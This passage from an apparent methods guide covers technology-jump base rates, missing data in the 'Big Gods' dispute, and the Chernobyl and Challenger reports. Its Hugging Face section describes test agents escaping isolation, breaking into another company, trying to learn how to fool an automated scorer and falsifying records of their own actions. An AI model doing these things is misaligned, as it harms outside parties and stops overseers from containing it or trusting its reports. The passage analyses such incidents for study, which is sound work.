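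- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919
- the George Washington Bridge in New York
- nuclear weapons
- the Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris in the First World War
- the first intercontinental ballistic missile
- a superconductor that worked at a much higher temperature than earlier ones

Some events count more than once, so there are more jumps than events. The *Great Eastern* appears under two measures of ship size, and the 1919 flight appears under both passenger travel and bomb delivery. The twelve trends are therefore weaker evidence than twelve unrelated ones would be. Some of the ten events are also linked, since the *Great Eastern* laid the second cable.

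AI Impacts says its 32% figure could at best inform an upper bound on how often such jumps occur, because its researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain them. An invented example shows how much this selection could inflate the figure. Suppose there are 1,000 trends in the world and 40 of them, or 4%, contain a large jump. People remember dramatic stories, so they suggest 30 of those 40 trends but only 64 of the other 960. Of the 94 trends on the resulting list, 32% contain a jump. Even if researchers measured every trend on the list carefully, they would get the published figure, which would be eight times the true rate.

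Two omissions may have lowered the figure. The researchers covered only a short period for some trends, so they may have missed jumps outside it. They also excluded jumps where the earlier data was too poor to establish a trend, and some of those were probably real. This is why the group calls the figure a *loose* upper bound. But the selection was so deliberate that it probably raised the figure more than these omissions lowered it.

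### A broader sample

The forecaster Nuño Sempere had made a similar point in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* about his own research on the *Great Eastern*. Someone had told him about the ship because it was surprising, so he could not use it to estimate how common such surprises were. He suggested working through a ready-made list instead.

He later did this with 50 technologies from Wikipedia's list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps when they wrote it. After reading about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, he judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not. He rated 12 of the 19 jumps as "big", which is 24% of the list. To compare this with the earlier study, he assumed that a more thorough investigation would find a third of the 12 to be large and robust, which gives 4 technologies out of 50, or 8%.

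The 8% depends heavily on the assumption that one third of the big jumps would hold up under closer study. If half did, the figure would be 12%, and if a quarter did, it would be 6%. In the first study, 32% of the trends that looked promising and had usable data had a large and robust jump. That is close to one third, but it can't justify the assumption, because Sempere needed the share of his own "big" ratings that would pass the same test.

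The two projects overlap on eight technologies, which provides a little direct evidence. Sempere rated seven of them as plausibly big jumps, and the earlier measurements found large and robust jumps in three of those seven. Three sevenths of twelve is about five technologies, or 10% of his list, so his guess was reasonable. But seven cases can't establish a proportion precisely. An analyst who starts with no view about the true share should put it between about 19% and 71%, with 90% confidence, and the resulting percentage of his list between about 5% and 17%.

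Sempere suspected that the test for robustness was too strict, because it discards real jumps for which the data are poor. His example was the fall in book prices after Europeans began printing, which the first study did not class as large and robust. His list also has a bias, because Wikipedia's editors mostly record technologies that caught on, a habit Edgerton criticized in historians. The 8% is therefore weak evidence about inventions that failed.

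The two percentages also count different things. Sempere counted technologies, some as broad as robotics and some as narrow as condoms, while the earlier study counted trends, several of which can belong to one technology. The gap between 8% and 32% is therefore good evidence that selection mattered, but it doesn't measure how much. Sempere then raised his own starting figure for AI from roughly 10% to about 30%, partly because he thought GPT-3, a 2020 language model, might have been a jump itself. He admitted that he had no principled method for doing this. Because the adjustment roughly tripled his estimate, it deserves at least as much scrutiny as the base rate.

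### Choosing what to divide by

The same ten events give very different frequencies depending on the denominator, which is the number an analyst divides by.

| Divided by | Frequency of large, robust jumps | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| Areas of technology | 9 of 21, or 43% | Whether any trend studied in an area ever jumped |
| Trends | 12 of 38, or 32% | Whether a trend ever jumped in the years covered |
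| New data points | 1.4% | Whether the next recorded advance was a jump |
| Years, averaged across trends | 0.1% a year, or about 1% a decade | How often a typical trend jumped |
| Years, all trends pooled | 0.02% a year, or about 0.2% a decade | How often a typical year of data contained a jump |

The last two rows differ because they weight long trends differently. Suppose one trend has a single jump in 100 years and another has none in 9,900 years. Their rates are 1% and zero a year, which average 0.5%. Pooling the trends gives one jump in 10,000 years, or 0.01% a year. The study's pooled figure is low mainly because a few of its trends, such as the heights of buildings, cover thousands of years with very little data. The study's averaged figure, about five times higher, is probably the better guide to modern technology.

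An analyst asking whether one particular measure of AI performance will jump in the next decade should start from the 1%. The 32% doesn't answer her question because it doesn't cover a fixed period. It combines the image recognition contest, which the researchers followed for two years, with building records going back to prehistory.

She may really want to know whether *any* of several measures will jump. With 20 independent measures, each with a 0.1% chance a year, the probability of at least one jump in ten years is

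1 − (1 − 0.001)^(20 × 10) = 18%

AI measures tend to rise together, so the true answer would be between 1% and 18%. Neither figure is wrong, but people may use the same evidence to reassure others with the 1% or alarm them with the 18%.

The figure for data points is the easiest to misuse, because recording a trend more often adds data points without adding jumps. The 1.4% chance of a jump per data point comes from trends in which records often arrived years apart, so an analyst can't apply it to an AI benchmark with a new record every month. Doing so would give about a 16% chance of a jump each year, more than 150 times the yearly figure in the table.

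The starting date also affects the rate in Sempere's data. Among the technologies that jumped, the average wait was 1,055 years from the technology's first mention, which suggests a rate of about 0.1% a year. When he left out printing and started the clock in 1750, or at the technology's beginning if that was later, the average wait was 88 years, or about 1% a year. He had good reason to prefer the later start, because his list contained no jumps between printing in 1450 and the petroleum industry in 1850. But both rates cover only technologies that jumped. When he included those that didn't, the rate was again roughly 0.1% a year. That matches the figure in the table, but the two come from different samples and periods, so neither confirms the other. The original selection bias remains under all of these choices and affects every row in the table.

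### The assumed trend

A jump is a departure from an expected path, so its size depends on what the researcher expected. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* had no long record of the world's largest ships, so it compared the *Great Eastern* with British warships, using a chart compiled by two Wikipedia contributors. If warships were growing by a constant percentage each year, the ship was 416 years ahead of the trend in tonnage and 407 years ahead in weight.

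But the warships' growth was speeding up, and a hyperbola fits it better. The formula is

tonnage = (1 / (c × year + d))^(1/3)

where c and d are constants that the researchers fitted to the data. As the years pass, the term c × year + d shrinks towards zero, and the predicted tonnage grows without limit. It reaches infinity in about 1869. On this curve a ship of any size whatever was due by 1869, so a ship launched in 1858 could be at most 11 years early. The *Great Eastern* was exactly that.

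Sempere's third measure of the *Great Eastern* was the time until someone built a longer ship, which took 41 years, until the *Oceanic* of 1899. This method doesn't require fitting a curve, but it does require hindsight, since nobody in 1858 knew when a longer ship would be built.

So the same ship was 416, 41 or 11 years ahead of the trend, depending on the curve, and only the first counts as large. If the researchers had used the hyperbola, neither measure of ship size would have shown a large and robust jump, and the share of trends with one would have fallen from 32% to 26%.

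Neither curve is satisfactory. The exponential curve puts the tonnage of eleven British warships at least ten years ahead of trend, which suggests that it missed the acceleration. The hyperbola predicts infinitely large ships, but the record stood for decades. The *Great Eastern* was surely a surprise, and apparently a poor investment, so it seems right to call the ship a jump, even though the figure of 416 is unreliable.

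Extrapolating a quantity or its logarithm can give very different estimates of how early an event came. In Sempere's data on the fastest journeys around the world, Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 came one year earlier than predicted when he extrapolated the time in hours, and 27.5 years earlier when he extrapolated its logarithm. The first method would eventually have predicted negative travel times, which is a good reason to prefer the second. An analyst should choose a type of curve before she looks at the event she cares about, fit it only to earlier data, and also report the result under at least one alternative.

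### Dates and other small errors

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* first dates the printing press to 1492, then says a few paragraphs later that Gutenberg invented it around 1439. The main study repeats the 1492 date, which is about forty years too late, since Gutenberg was printing books by the 1450s.

The mistake doesn't affect the results. The study's source gives a single figure for all the books produced in each century up to 1500, so the press falls between the same two data points with either date, and the calculated jump is still 180 years. (The researchers warn that such a jump, in data with one point per century, might have been imperceptible from year to year.) But the date would matter to someone who copied it to work out how fast printing spread, because by 1500 printers would have had about sixty years on one date and eight on the other.

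Other dates go directly into the formula. In the earlier example, a technology improved by 2 units a year before jumping from 600 to 800. If that rate came from a rise of 40 units over 20 years, and a historian had misdated the start of the rise by ten years, the rise might have taken 30 years or 10. The jump would then be 145 or 45 years instead of 95, so a ten-year error could move the case into the "large" category. When a result is close to a threshold, the analyst should first trace the dates behind it.

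The group expects its collection to contain many minor errors because its researchers often found and corrected them. For example, Grace counts 37 trends, while the main page has 38. She would not be surprised by many small changes but expects the broad outlines to hold. That seems fair for the list of events, most of which were dramatic by any measure, but less so for the percentages, since reclassifying two trends changes the main percentage by about five points.

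Missing records can also make gradual progress look like a sudden jump. Two cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, each seem to have brought more than a thousand years' worth of progress in how much cotton one person could clean in a day. The researchers thought this could easily be because they knew little about earlier gins, so they apparently left both out of their count of large jumps.

### When "unknown" becomes "no"

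A much larger project made the opposite mistake and treated missing data as evidence. Seshat is a databank in which researchers code what historians and archaeologists know about past societies, century by century. In 2019 a team led by the anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse used it in a paper in *Nature* to test the "Big Gods" hypothesis, which holds that belief in gods who punish immoral behaviour helped large, complex societies to form. The paper drew on 414 societies, according to LSE's *A fresh look at the origins of moralising religions*, and concluded that such gods appeared only after societies had reached about a million people. If so, belief in them could not have caused that growth.

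Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, examined the original paper's data and computer code. Of the 801 observations about moralizing gods, 490 (61%) were recorded as "unknown" or "suspected unknown". The original team's code changed all of them to "absent", and the paper did not say so. For the twelve regions in the paper's main test, only one observation in the databank, from China, recorded moralizing gods as known to be absent before they first appeared.

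The blanks were more common for small, early societies, because evidence about beliefs mostly comes from writing and those societies rarely had any. In the databank, for example, moralizing gods first appear in Hawai'i when Europeans arrived and wrote about them, although reconstructions from Polynesian ethnography suggest that Hawaiians believed in such gods well before that. Treating blanks as absence therefore made moralizing gods look like a late development and a feature of large societies.

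When Beheim and colleagues dropped the unknown values, moralizing gods became probable at much lower levels of social complexity. They also moved each first appearance back by one century, the smallest step in the data. In the original analysis, complexity had grown faster before the gods appeared than after. With the dates moved, it grew faster after. (Several of these critics work on a rival database of religious history, which they disclosed.)

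One of the original co-authors answered an early version of this criticism in *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods*. In six of the twelve regions, conquerors or missionaries had brought the beliefs with them. Moving the dates back in those regions meant assuming, for example, that Buddhism was in Japan a century before anyone brought it from the mainland. A shift of 100 years did not reverse the pattern in any of the other six regions, and it took a shift of 500 years to reverse it in three of them.

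That is a good objection to the one-century test, but it does not vindicate the paper. When Beheim and colleagues left out the same six regions, the original finding disappeared as well. Complexity grew at about the same rate before and after the gods appeared, with no statistically detectable difference, and a shift of 300 years reversed the result. Whether 300 years is too much depends on how long people held these beliefs before anyone wrote them down, which the databank doesn't record. The co-author also said that only one of the paper's analyses had turned unknowns into absences, but the critics cited the line of code that did so in each of two analyses. They could do this only because the team had published its code.

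### After the retraction

Whitehouse, Francois and colleagues had retracted the paper by July 2021. Their 2022 paper, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, reported that the main finding still held after they corrected the errors and expanded the data.

In a companion paper, *Explaining the Rise of Moralizing Religions* (2021), Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues now handle gaps by using separate codes for "absent", "inferred absent" and "unknown". If good evidence shows that a belief was absent at one date, they may infer that it was absent earlier too, unless there are signs of conquest, migration or some other rapid change. They ran the analysis with these inferences and without them, dropping the unknown cases. In both versions, moralizing religion did not drive complexity. On average, it rose about 300 years after societies became highly complex, and warfare and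 farming seemed to drive both the religion and the complexity.

This is a great improvement, because readers can see which values are guesses and whether the guesses matter. The team also tried a looser measure, under which moralizing beliefs appeared about 1,000 years earlier on average, and still found no effect on complexity. But some of the original difficulty remains, because one of the eight components of the complexity score is the sophistication of a society's information systems. Societies that kept few records therefore tend both to score low on complexity and to have unknown beliefs. Turchin and colleagues acknowledge that dropping the unknowns leaves a sample of well-documented societies, but they don't consider in either of their two versions what would follow if most of the undocumented societies did have moralizing gods.

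In *Big Gods and Big Societies*, Turchin calls the new results a decisive rejection of the hypothesis and says that five of six published commentaries were quite positive. The sixth, by Purzycki and colleagues, criticized every stage of the work, from producing the data to reporting it. Turchin replied that they lacked the statistical expertise to judge. An analyst who isn't a specialist can't settle this dispute, but she can see that the retraction showed that the first paper's evidence was inadequate, but not that its conclusion was false.

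### Coding a silence

As with the Cold War historians, a source's silence about something is the strongest evidence of its absence when the source would probably have mentioned it. If the source would have mentioned it 90% of the time, silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.1, because silence is 10% likely if the thing was there and 100% likely if it wasn't. If the source would have mentioned it only 5% of the time, the ratio is 0.95, and silence is almost no evidence. Where nobody was writing, as in Hawai'i before Europeans came, the ratio is 1.

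Cirone and Spirling give examples of both kinds. A nineteenth-century district with no school records may have had no schools, or no one may have collected the figures. If the district was mountainous and thinly populated, it more likely had no schools. In a country whose newspapers gave prominent coverage to politicians' family connections, a lack of reports about a candidate's relatives suggests that none held office, but elsewhere it may mean only that no reporter asked.

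When an analyst can't tell how to code a case, she should code it as "unknown" and calculate the frequency both ways. Suppose she wants to know how often developers knew about a technology's main danger before they released it. She codes 40 technologies and finds that the developers knew in 10 cases and did not know in 6. In the other 24, she can't tell from the histories.

| Treatment of the 24 unknown cases | Share of developers who knew |
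|---|---|
| Count them as "did not know" | 10 of 40, or 25% |
| Leave them out | 10 of 16, or 63% |
| Count them as "knew" | 34 of 40, or 85% |

The gap between the lowest and highest possible answers always equals the share of cases that are unknown, which is 60 percentage points here and would have been 61 in the Seshat data. No statistical method can narrow that range without an assumption about the missing cases. Leaving them out assumes that the documented cases are typical, which is doubtful here because internal papers often become public only when someone sues. Counts from AI incident databases have the same weakness. If her argument needs the share to be above half, she would do better to spend a week looking for company records on a few of the 24 undocumented cases than to refine her analysis of the 16 documented ones.

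## Reading an accident report

Much of what analysts know about accidents comes from incident reports, which are accounts of harmful or potentially harmful events written by operators, investigators, regulators or journalists. These writers often have evidence that no later historian can get, because they can examine the wreckage and question witnesses within days. But they also know the outcome, may work for someone who could be blamed, and usually have to publish before all the evidence is in. Some famous reports were wrong about important causes.

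### Questions to ask first

An analyst can learn a lot about a report from its preface, its statement of scope and its footnotes. Before relying on the findings, she should ask:

- Who commissioned it? That person or body may have chosen the investigators, set the deadline and decided what to publish.
- What access did the authors have? Investigators who can open any file may find things that nobody thought to give them. Those who work from a selection depend on whoever made it.
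- What did the authors leave out of scope, and what did anyone redact? If the terms of an investigation exclude a subject, the report's silence about it is no evidence either way.
- Where did the search for causes stop?
- Who takes the blame under this explanation, and who would take it under the main alternative?

Unwelcome answers don't make a report false. They help her decide which findings need support from somewhere else.

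Where an investigation stops matters because every cause has causes of its own. Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the right dose of a drug. She misread the pump's display, which made the decimal point hard to see. The manufacturer had tested the display only in bright light, and the regulator had not asked for more. An investigator could stop at any of these causes and write a true report, but the stopping point would determine whether the report recommended retraining nurses, redesigning the pump, or changing the rules for testing. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, argued in 1990 that investigators tend to stop when they reach a familiar kind of cause that they know how to fix.

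What counts as familiar depends on an investigator's ideas about how accidents happen. Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel examined eight Swedish investigation manuals in 2009 and found that each contained a model of how accidents happen, which specified the kinds of factor to look for. They summed this up as "what you look for is what you find". They studied manuals and did not give the same accident to teams using different models, so their work is better evidence of how a model influences an investigation than of how much it does.

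### Knowing how it ended

Hindsight bias affects every accident investigator, because they all know the outcome before they start. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published experiments that measured the effect. He gave people a short description of the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some read only the background. The others also read how the war had ended, but Fischhoff gave each group a different ending, so most of them read a false one. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the background.

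People who had read no ending gave a British victory a probability of about 34% on average, while those who believed that the British had won gave it 57%. Among people who believed that the Gurkhas had won, the estimate for a Gurkha victory rose from about 21% to 38%. Each group thought its own ending had been the more likely one, so the background can't have persuaded them. The groups also disagreed about which background facts had mattered. In a later experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, and they still gave inflated estimates.

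To an investigator reading the log after an explosion, an odd reading that an operator ignored looks like a warning, and the fifty others that led to nothing look irrelevant. Paul Slovic and Baruch Fischhoff found in 1977 that people showed less hindsight bias when they had to explain how a different result could have happened. An analyst can try the same exercise with each warning in a report. She should also ask how often staff saw similar signals in ordinary weeks. If operators get 200 alarms of one kind in a year and one of them precedes an accident, an alarm of that kind meant a 0.5% chance of an accident.

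### Chernobyl, in 1986 and 1992

On 26 April 1986 a reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test. In August, Soviet experts described the accident at a meeting in Vienna. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, then published a report based largely on their account. INSAG mentioned weaknesses in the reactor's design but stressed that the operators had broken a series of rules and disabled safety systems.

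INSAG published a very different account in 1992, after Soviet investigators had gone back over the evidence. In 1986 it had written that the rules forbade running the reactor for long at low power, but it now reported that no such rule had existed. It also concluded that the operators had not contributed to the explosion by disconnecting the emergency cooling system. INSAG now put much more weight on the reactor's design. In this type of reactor, extra boiling in the core could raise the power, which caused more boiling. Inserting the control rods to shut the reactor down could also raise the power briefly before lowering it. Engineers had seen the control rods do this at another plant in 1983, but nobody had properly warned the operators. INSAG still criticised the operators for putting the reactor into a dangerous state, but it found that the designers and regulators had a poor safety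 culture too, meaning that they habitually gave safety too little priority.

A reader in 1986 who asked who would take the blame would have had good reason to be cautious about the Soviet account. Valery Legasov, who led the Soviet delegation, was a senior official of the institute that had supervised the science behind the reactor, and his government was still running other reactors of the same type. Both he and his government had much more to lose if the accident was blamed on a faulty design than on careless operators. The same question applies to the later version, because Nikolai Shteynberg, who led one of the Soviet reviews behind it, had worked at Chernobyl and may have sympathised with its staff. But his main points concerned written rules and the physics of the control rods, which other people could check.

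An analyst who relied on INSAG's 1986 report on Chernobyl would have inferred that such an accident required several deliberate violations in one night. She would have judged a repeat very unlikely at any plant with disciplined staff, and recommended training and enforcement. From the 1992 report, she would have inferred that every unmodified reactor of this type could have such an accident, and that a crew could come close to one without knowing, so she would have recommended changing the reactors. Someone who now cites Chernobyl to argue that advanced technology is safe when its users follow the rules is relying on the 1986 account, which INSAG withdrew.

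### Challenger, the commission and the historian

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. President Reagan appointed a commission led by William Rogers to investigate. In its report that June, the commission traced the physical cause to rubber seals in a joint of one booster rocket, which had failed to hold back hot gas in the cold. It also called the decision to launch flawed. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued against it. Their managers overruled them after NASA officials challenged the recommendation, and the people with the final say at NASA never learned of the dispute.

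The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent about a decade on the same events and published *The Challenger Launch Decision* in 1996. She had expected to find that managers broke rules under pressure to keep to the schedule, but she found that they had mostly followed NASA's procedures. The "waivers" in the files, which outsiders had taken as evidence that managers brushed safety rules aside, were a formal step that NASA's rules provided for. Each time seals came back damaged from earlier flights, engineers analysed the damage and judged it acceptable, and that judgment became the starting point for the next. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance".

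The two accounts overlap more than people sometimes suggest. The commission's report has a chapter on the long history of the seal problem, and Vaughan drew heavily on the commission's documents and interviews, so her book isn't fully independent evidence about the facts. They differ mainly in where their explanations stop. An analyst who read only the commission's account of the launch decision would conclude that particular managers had judged badly and failed to pass on a warning, and would expect better managers and a clearer chain of communication to prevent most such accidents. After reading Vaughan, the analyst would also worry about organisations where everyone follows the rules, and would check whether their standard of acceptable risk had slipped over the years.

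NASA replaced managers and changed its procedures after the *Challenger* accident in 1986, so the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 is a partial test of Vaughan's account. Foam had broken off and struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem, which fits her account well. The board that investigated *Columbia* endorsed her explanation, but she worked with the board, so its endorsement is weaker evidence than the flight records. One weakness of her account is that if everyone conformed to the culture, it is hard to say what anyone should have done differently on the evening before the *Challenger* launch.

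Before the launch, engineers had looked for a link between temperature and seal damage mainly among flights with damaged seals, where the link was not obvious. The commission added the flights without damage. All four of the coldest earlier launches had damaged seals, compared with only three of about twenty warmer ones. Hindsight led the commission to look at temperature, but the engineers were already arguing about temperature that night and had access to the data.

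### Three accounts of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Analysts now have three main accounts of why. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. On the same day METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation it carried out with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The third account is the lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November.

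OpenAI investigated itself, with help from outside advisers including the security company CrowdStrike. OpenAI had more access than anyone else, but its report left out its continuing review of how staff respond to such incidents. It described the incident as "an outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The scenario combined impossible tasks, very persistent models, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their own work.

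METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI limited the scope to 26 June through 13 July, and nearly everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. They agreed to answer seven questions, including one OpenAI had added, but none covered how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public, though the investigators stated that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

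Bonta wants a court to hold OpenAI liable. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he called the break-in "entirely foreseeable" and blamed a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. A complaint is one side's argument, and a plaintiff has no duty to include evidence that helps the defendant. No court has ruled on the allegations, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* pointed out. But Bonta's office can demand evidence that OpenAI would not volunteer, and it served a subpoena in October. If the case goes forward, it could put internal documents on the public record, as the tobacco cases did.

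| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who started it | OpenAI | OpenAI invited them | The attorney general |
| Access | Its own records, systems and staff | About 1,300 agent transcripts, the agents' messages, and nine researchers | OpenAI's publications and what it told the state |
| Left out | The review of how staff respond to such incidents | Training, safeguards, and events outside the agreed dates | OpenAI's defence |
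| Where the causes stop | Test conditions, training and weak controls | The agents' reasoning and cooperation | Company culture |
| Who takes the blame | Mostly circumstances and technical systems | Nobody, since the terms excluded it | The company and its leaders |

Other writers stopped tracing the causes at different points. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress said in TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* that researchers had essentially triggered the incident by setting roughly 200 impossible tasks. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, blamed the design of the test environment and saw an ordinary failure to isolate hostile software. He is a security engineer, and security engineers know how to fix that kind of failure.

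These explanations can all be true, but they support different forecasts. If impossible tasks were the decisive cause, developers can remove most of the danger by checking their tests. If training had taught the models to get around obstacles, the danger will persist when the models do other work. There is strong evidence that the impossible tasks mattered. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. But OpenAI also found that, weeks before this test, probing for ways around restrictions had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model. The tasks may explain which agents misbehaved, and the training may explain why they misbehaved in this way.

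### How the motive changed

The accounts also differ on the agents' motives. Investigators use "motive" to mean the purpose that appears in the reasoning an agent wrote as it worked.

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had been "hyperfocused on finding a solution" and had broken in to get the answers to the test. Journalists repeated this explanation. In late July, for example, Fortune (2026) described the models as looking for answers that would let them pass. All these reports relied on the same few statements and logs, so the repetition added very little evidence.

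METR read the agents' own reasoning and concluded instead that they had attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce a correct answer to any of the tasks, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got it and fail them for cheating. They also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and succeeded in small ways in about 7% of the transcripts.

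The investigators' figures are less clear-cut than their summary. They had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. For about 60, the main motive was to understand or reach the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or other agents' work. When the classifier could assign several motives to one agent, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' work. OpenAI's first account therefore described a real motive, but probably not the main one, though the investigators did not have time to check the classifier's labels carefully.

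OpenAI's own publications are still inconsistent. Its technical report repeats that the agents were looking for solutions online. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary OpenAI published the same day, calls this a primary driver but then says that most of the agents already had the right answer and were worried about the scorer. OpenAI also disclosed that the scorer didn't make the check they were worried about, so the agents gained nothing. An analyst who cites "OpenAI's account" has to say which document she means.

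The motive matters for risk estimates because it determines which situations are dangerous. Suppose a company runs 100 long tests a year. For 20 of them, outsiders hold the answers, and in 80 the agents expect someone to check their methods. Suppose also that each test that gives agents a reason to break out carries a 1% chance of a serious escape. (All these numbers are invented.) If agents break out to steal answers, the probability of at least one escape in a year is

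1 − 0.99^20 = 18%

If they break out to learn how to fool the check, it is

1 − 0.99^80 = 55%

The two readings also call for different precautions. A company worried about theft could store the answers more securely, but that would not help against agents that already have the answers and want to hide how they got them. Stricter checks might even give such agents more reason to tamper with records. These agents were trying to fool a check that didn't exist, so an analyst has to consider what agents believe about oversight as well as what oversight exists.

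She shouldn't go further and conclude that the agents were hiding from people. METR found that the agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks but only rarely, and weakly, about deceiving humans. This finding also needs some caution, because the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read the transcripts. They noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

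### Were there warnings?

*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several signals, and Bonta's claim that the attack was foreseeable depends on them. OpenAI concedes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some of them could have led to an earlier response. In late May an internal team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about the same kind of test, and the staff on call advised that it could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. The tests resumed two days later, after repairs.

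The discovery of 5 July is better evidence of carelessness than the alert of 27 June. The alert is hard to judge without knowing how many similar alerts OpenAI's staff investigated that year and how many turned out to be harmless. Judging the discovery depends much less on such figures, because staff already knew that agents had defeated one of the controls meant to contain them. A careful person that day might have put the chance of an attack on another company at only a few per cent, but that could still have been enough to justify a longer pause. OpenAI adds that the people leading the response did not know how much the agents had been communicating, which resembles the commission's finding that the warning about *Challenger* never reached the most senior decision-makers.

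Hindsight can also make a remedy look more effective than it is. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But the company had improved its methods for detecting this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so a good result on the same incident is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch a different one. Testing it on incidents that its designers had never seen would be more informative.

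### The terms of access

People began asking for an outside investigation within days. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called on OpenAI to release the complete records to independent researchers (Shah 2026, *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*). OpenAI's own report did not satisfy this demand. Mowshowitz (2026, *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*) complained that it contained almost none of the models' actual reasoning and none from OpenAI's employees. Forlini (2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*) noted that the report also left out the exact instructions researchers gave the agents.

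The METR investigation filled some of these gaps, but critics questioned whether it was independent. OpenAI chose the dates, could remove non-public material, and could decline to invite the same people next time. The investigators acknowledged that their wish not to discourage companies from allowing such investigations had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. An analyst should therefore expect the report's tone to be, if anything, gentle.

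What the investigators could learn depended on the access OpenAI gave them. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts and then received about 200 more, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They later worked out that this set held only a minority of the relevant activity, which OpenAI estimated at roughly 30%. On the last visit they received about 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search that they could check, and estimated that they now had over 90%. They learned only then that agents had succeeded in falsifying some records, so a report written after the first visit would have missed this. OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting the investigators back, but it could have declined to.

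METR had already argued for more thorough investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to lead investigations of the most serious incidents, or at least to review them in depth. The researchers would need to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data, which could take weeks or months. METR's investigators interviewed OpenAI staff but could not use the main model or examine its training.

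The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, can compel evidence by law and decides for itself where to look. Courts can't admit its reports in lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier to look for causes without also deciding who pays. AI has no equivalent, so analysts have to combine a company's account of itself, an investigation on the company's terms, and an accusation in court. Staff might speak less freely to an official with compulsory powers than to invited researchers, but a company is likely to restrict voluntary access most when it has most to hide.

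### What one accident can support

An accident proves that a kind of failure is possible. The July 2026 accident showed that AI agents can organise an attack on another company without a human telling them to. It happened in a test where OpenAI had turned off some safeguards and given the agents a great deal of time, so it is weaker evidence about ordinary products. A good investigation also provides one account of how the failure happened. Comparisons within the accident, such as between solved and unsolved tasks, can make that account quite convincing, though INSAG's first report on Chernobyl is a reason to treat it as provisional.

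One accident does not show how often such failures happen. An analyst also needs to know how many times people ran the same risk without an accident. Shuttle flights are easy to count, and *Challenger* was lost on the 25th. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, reported that NASA managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. The probability of at least one loss in 25 flights is 0.025% on the managers' figure and 22% on the engineers', so the accident favoured the engineers' figure by a likelihood ratio of nearly 900. This was strong evidence that the managers' estimate was far too low, but one loss was not enough to estimate the rate precisely. The programme eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, a rate of about 1 in 68 rather than 1 in 25.

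It is much harder to say what corresponds to a flight in the Hugging Face case. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and that about 700 joined the attack. Dividing these numbers would give a rate of a few per cent or less, but only for agents joining this particular attack after reading one another's messages. To estimate the rate of such attacks, an analyst would have to treat the 700 agents as one accident and count whole tests, including those at other companies, after deciding which were similar enough to include.

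## Counting incidents and near misses

An analyst who wants to know how often AI systems cause harm needs a list of cases, and will usually start from one of two public lists. One is the AI Incident Database, which the engineer Sean McGregor began building in 2018 and which opened to the public in 2020. The other is a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Both lists have grown quickly. The growth may mean that AI is becoming more dangerous, but the totals also depend on how many people use AI, what journalists choose to cover, and how events become entries in each list.

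### From an event to an entry

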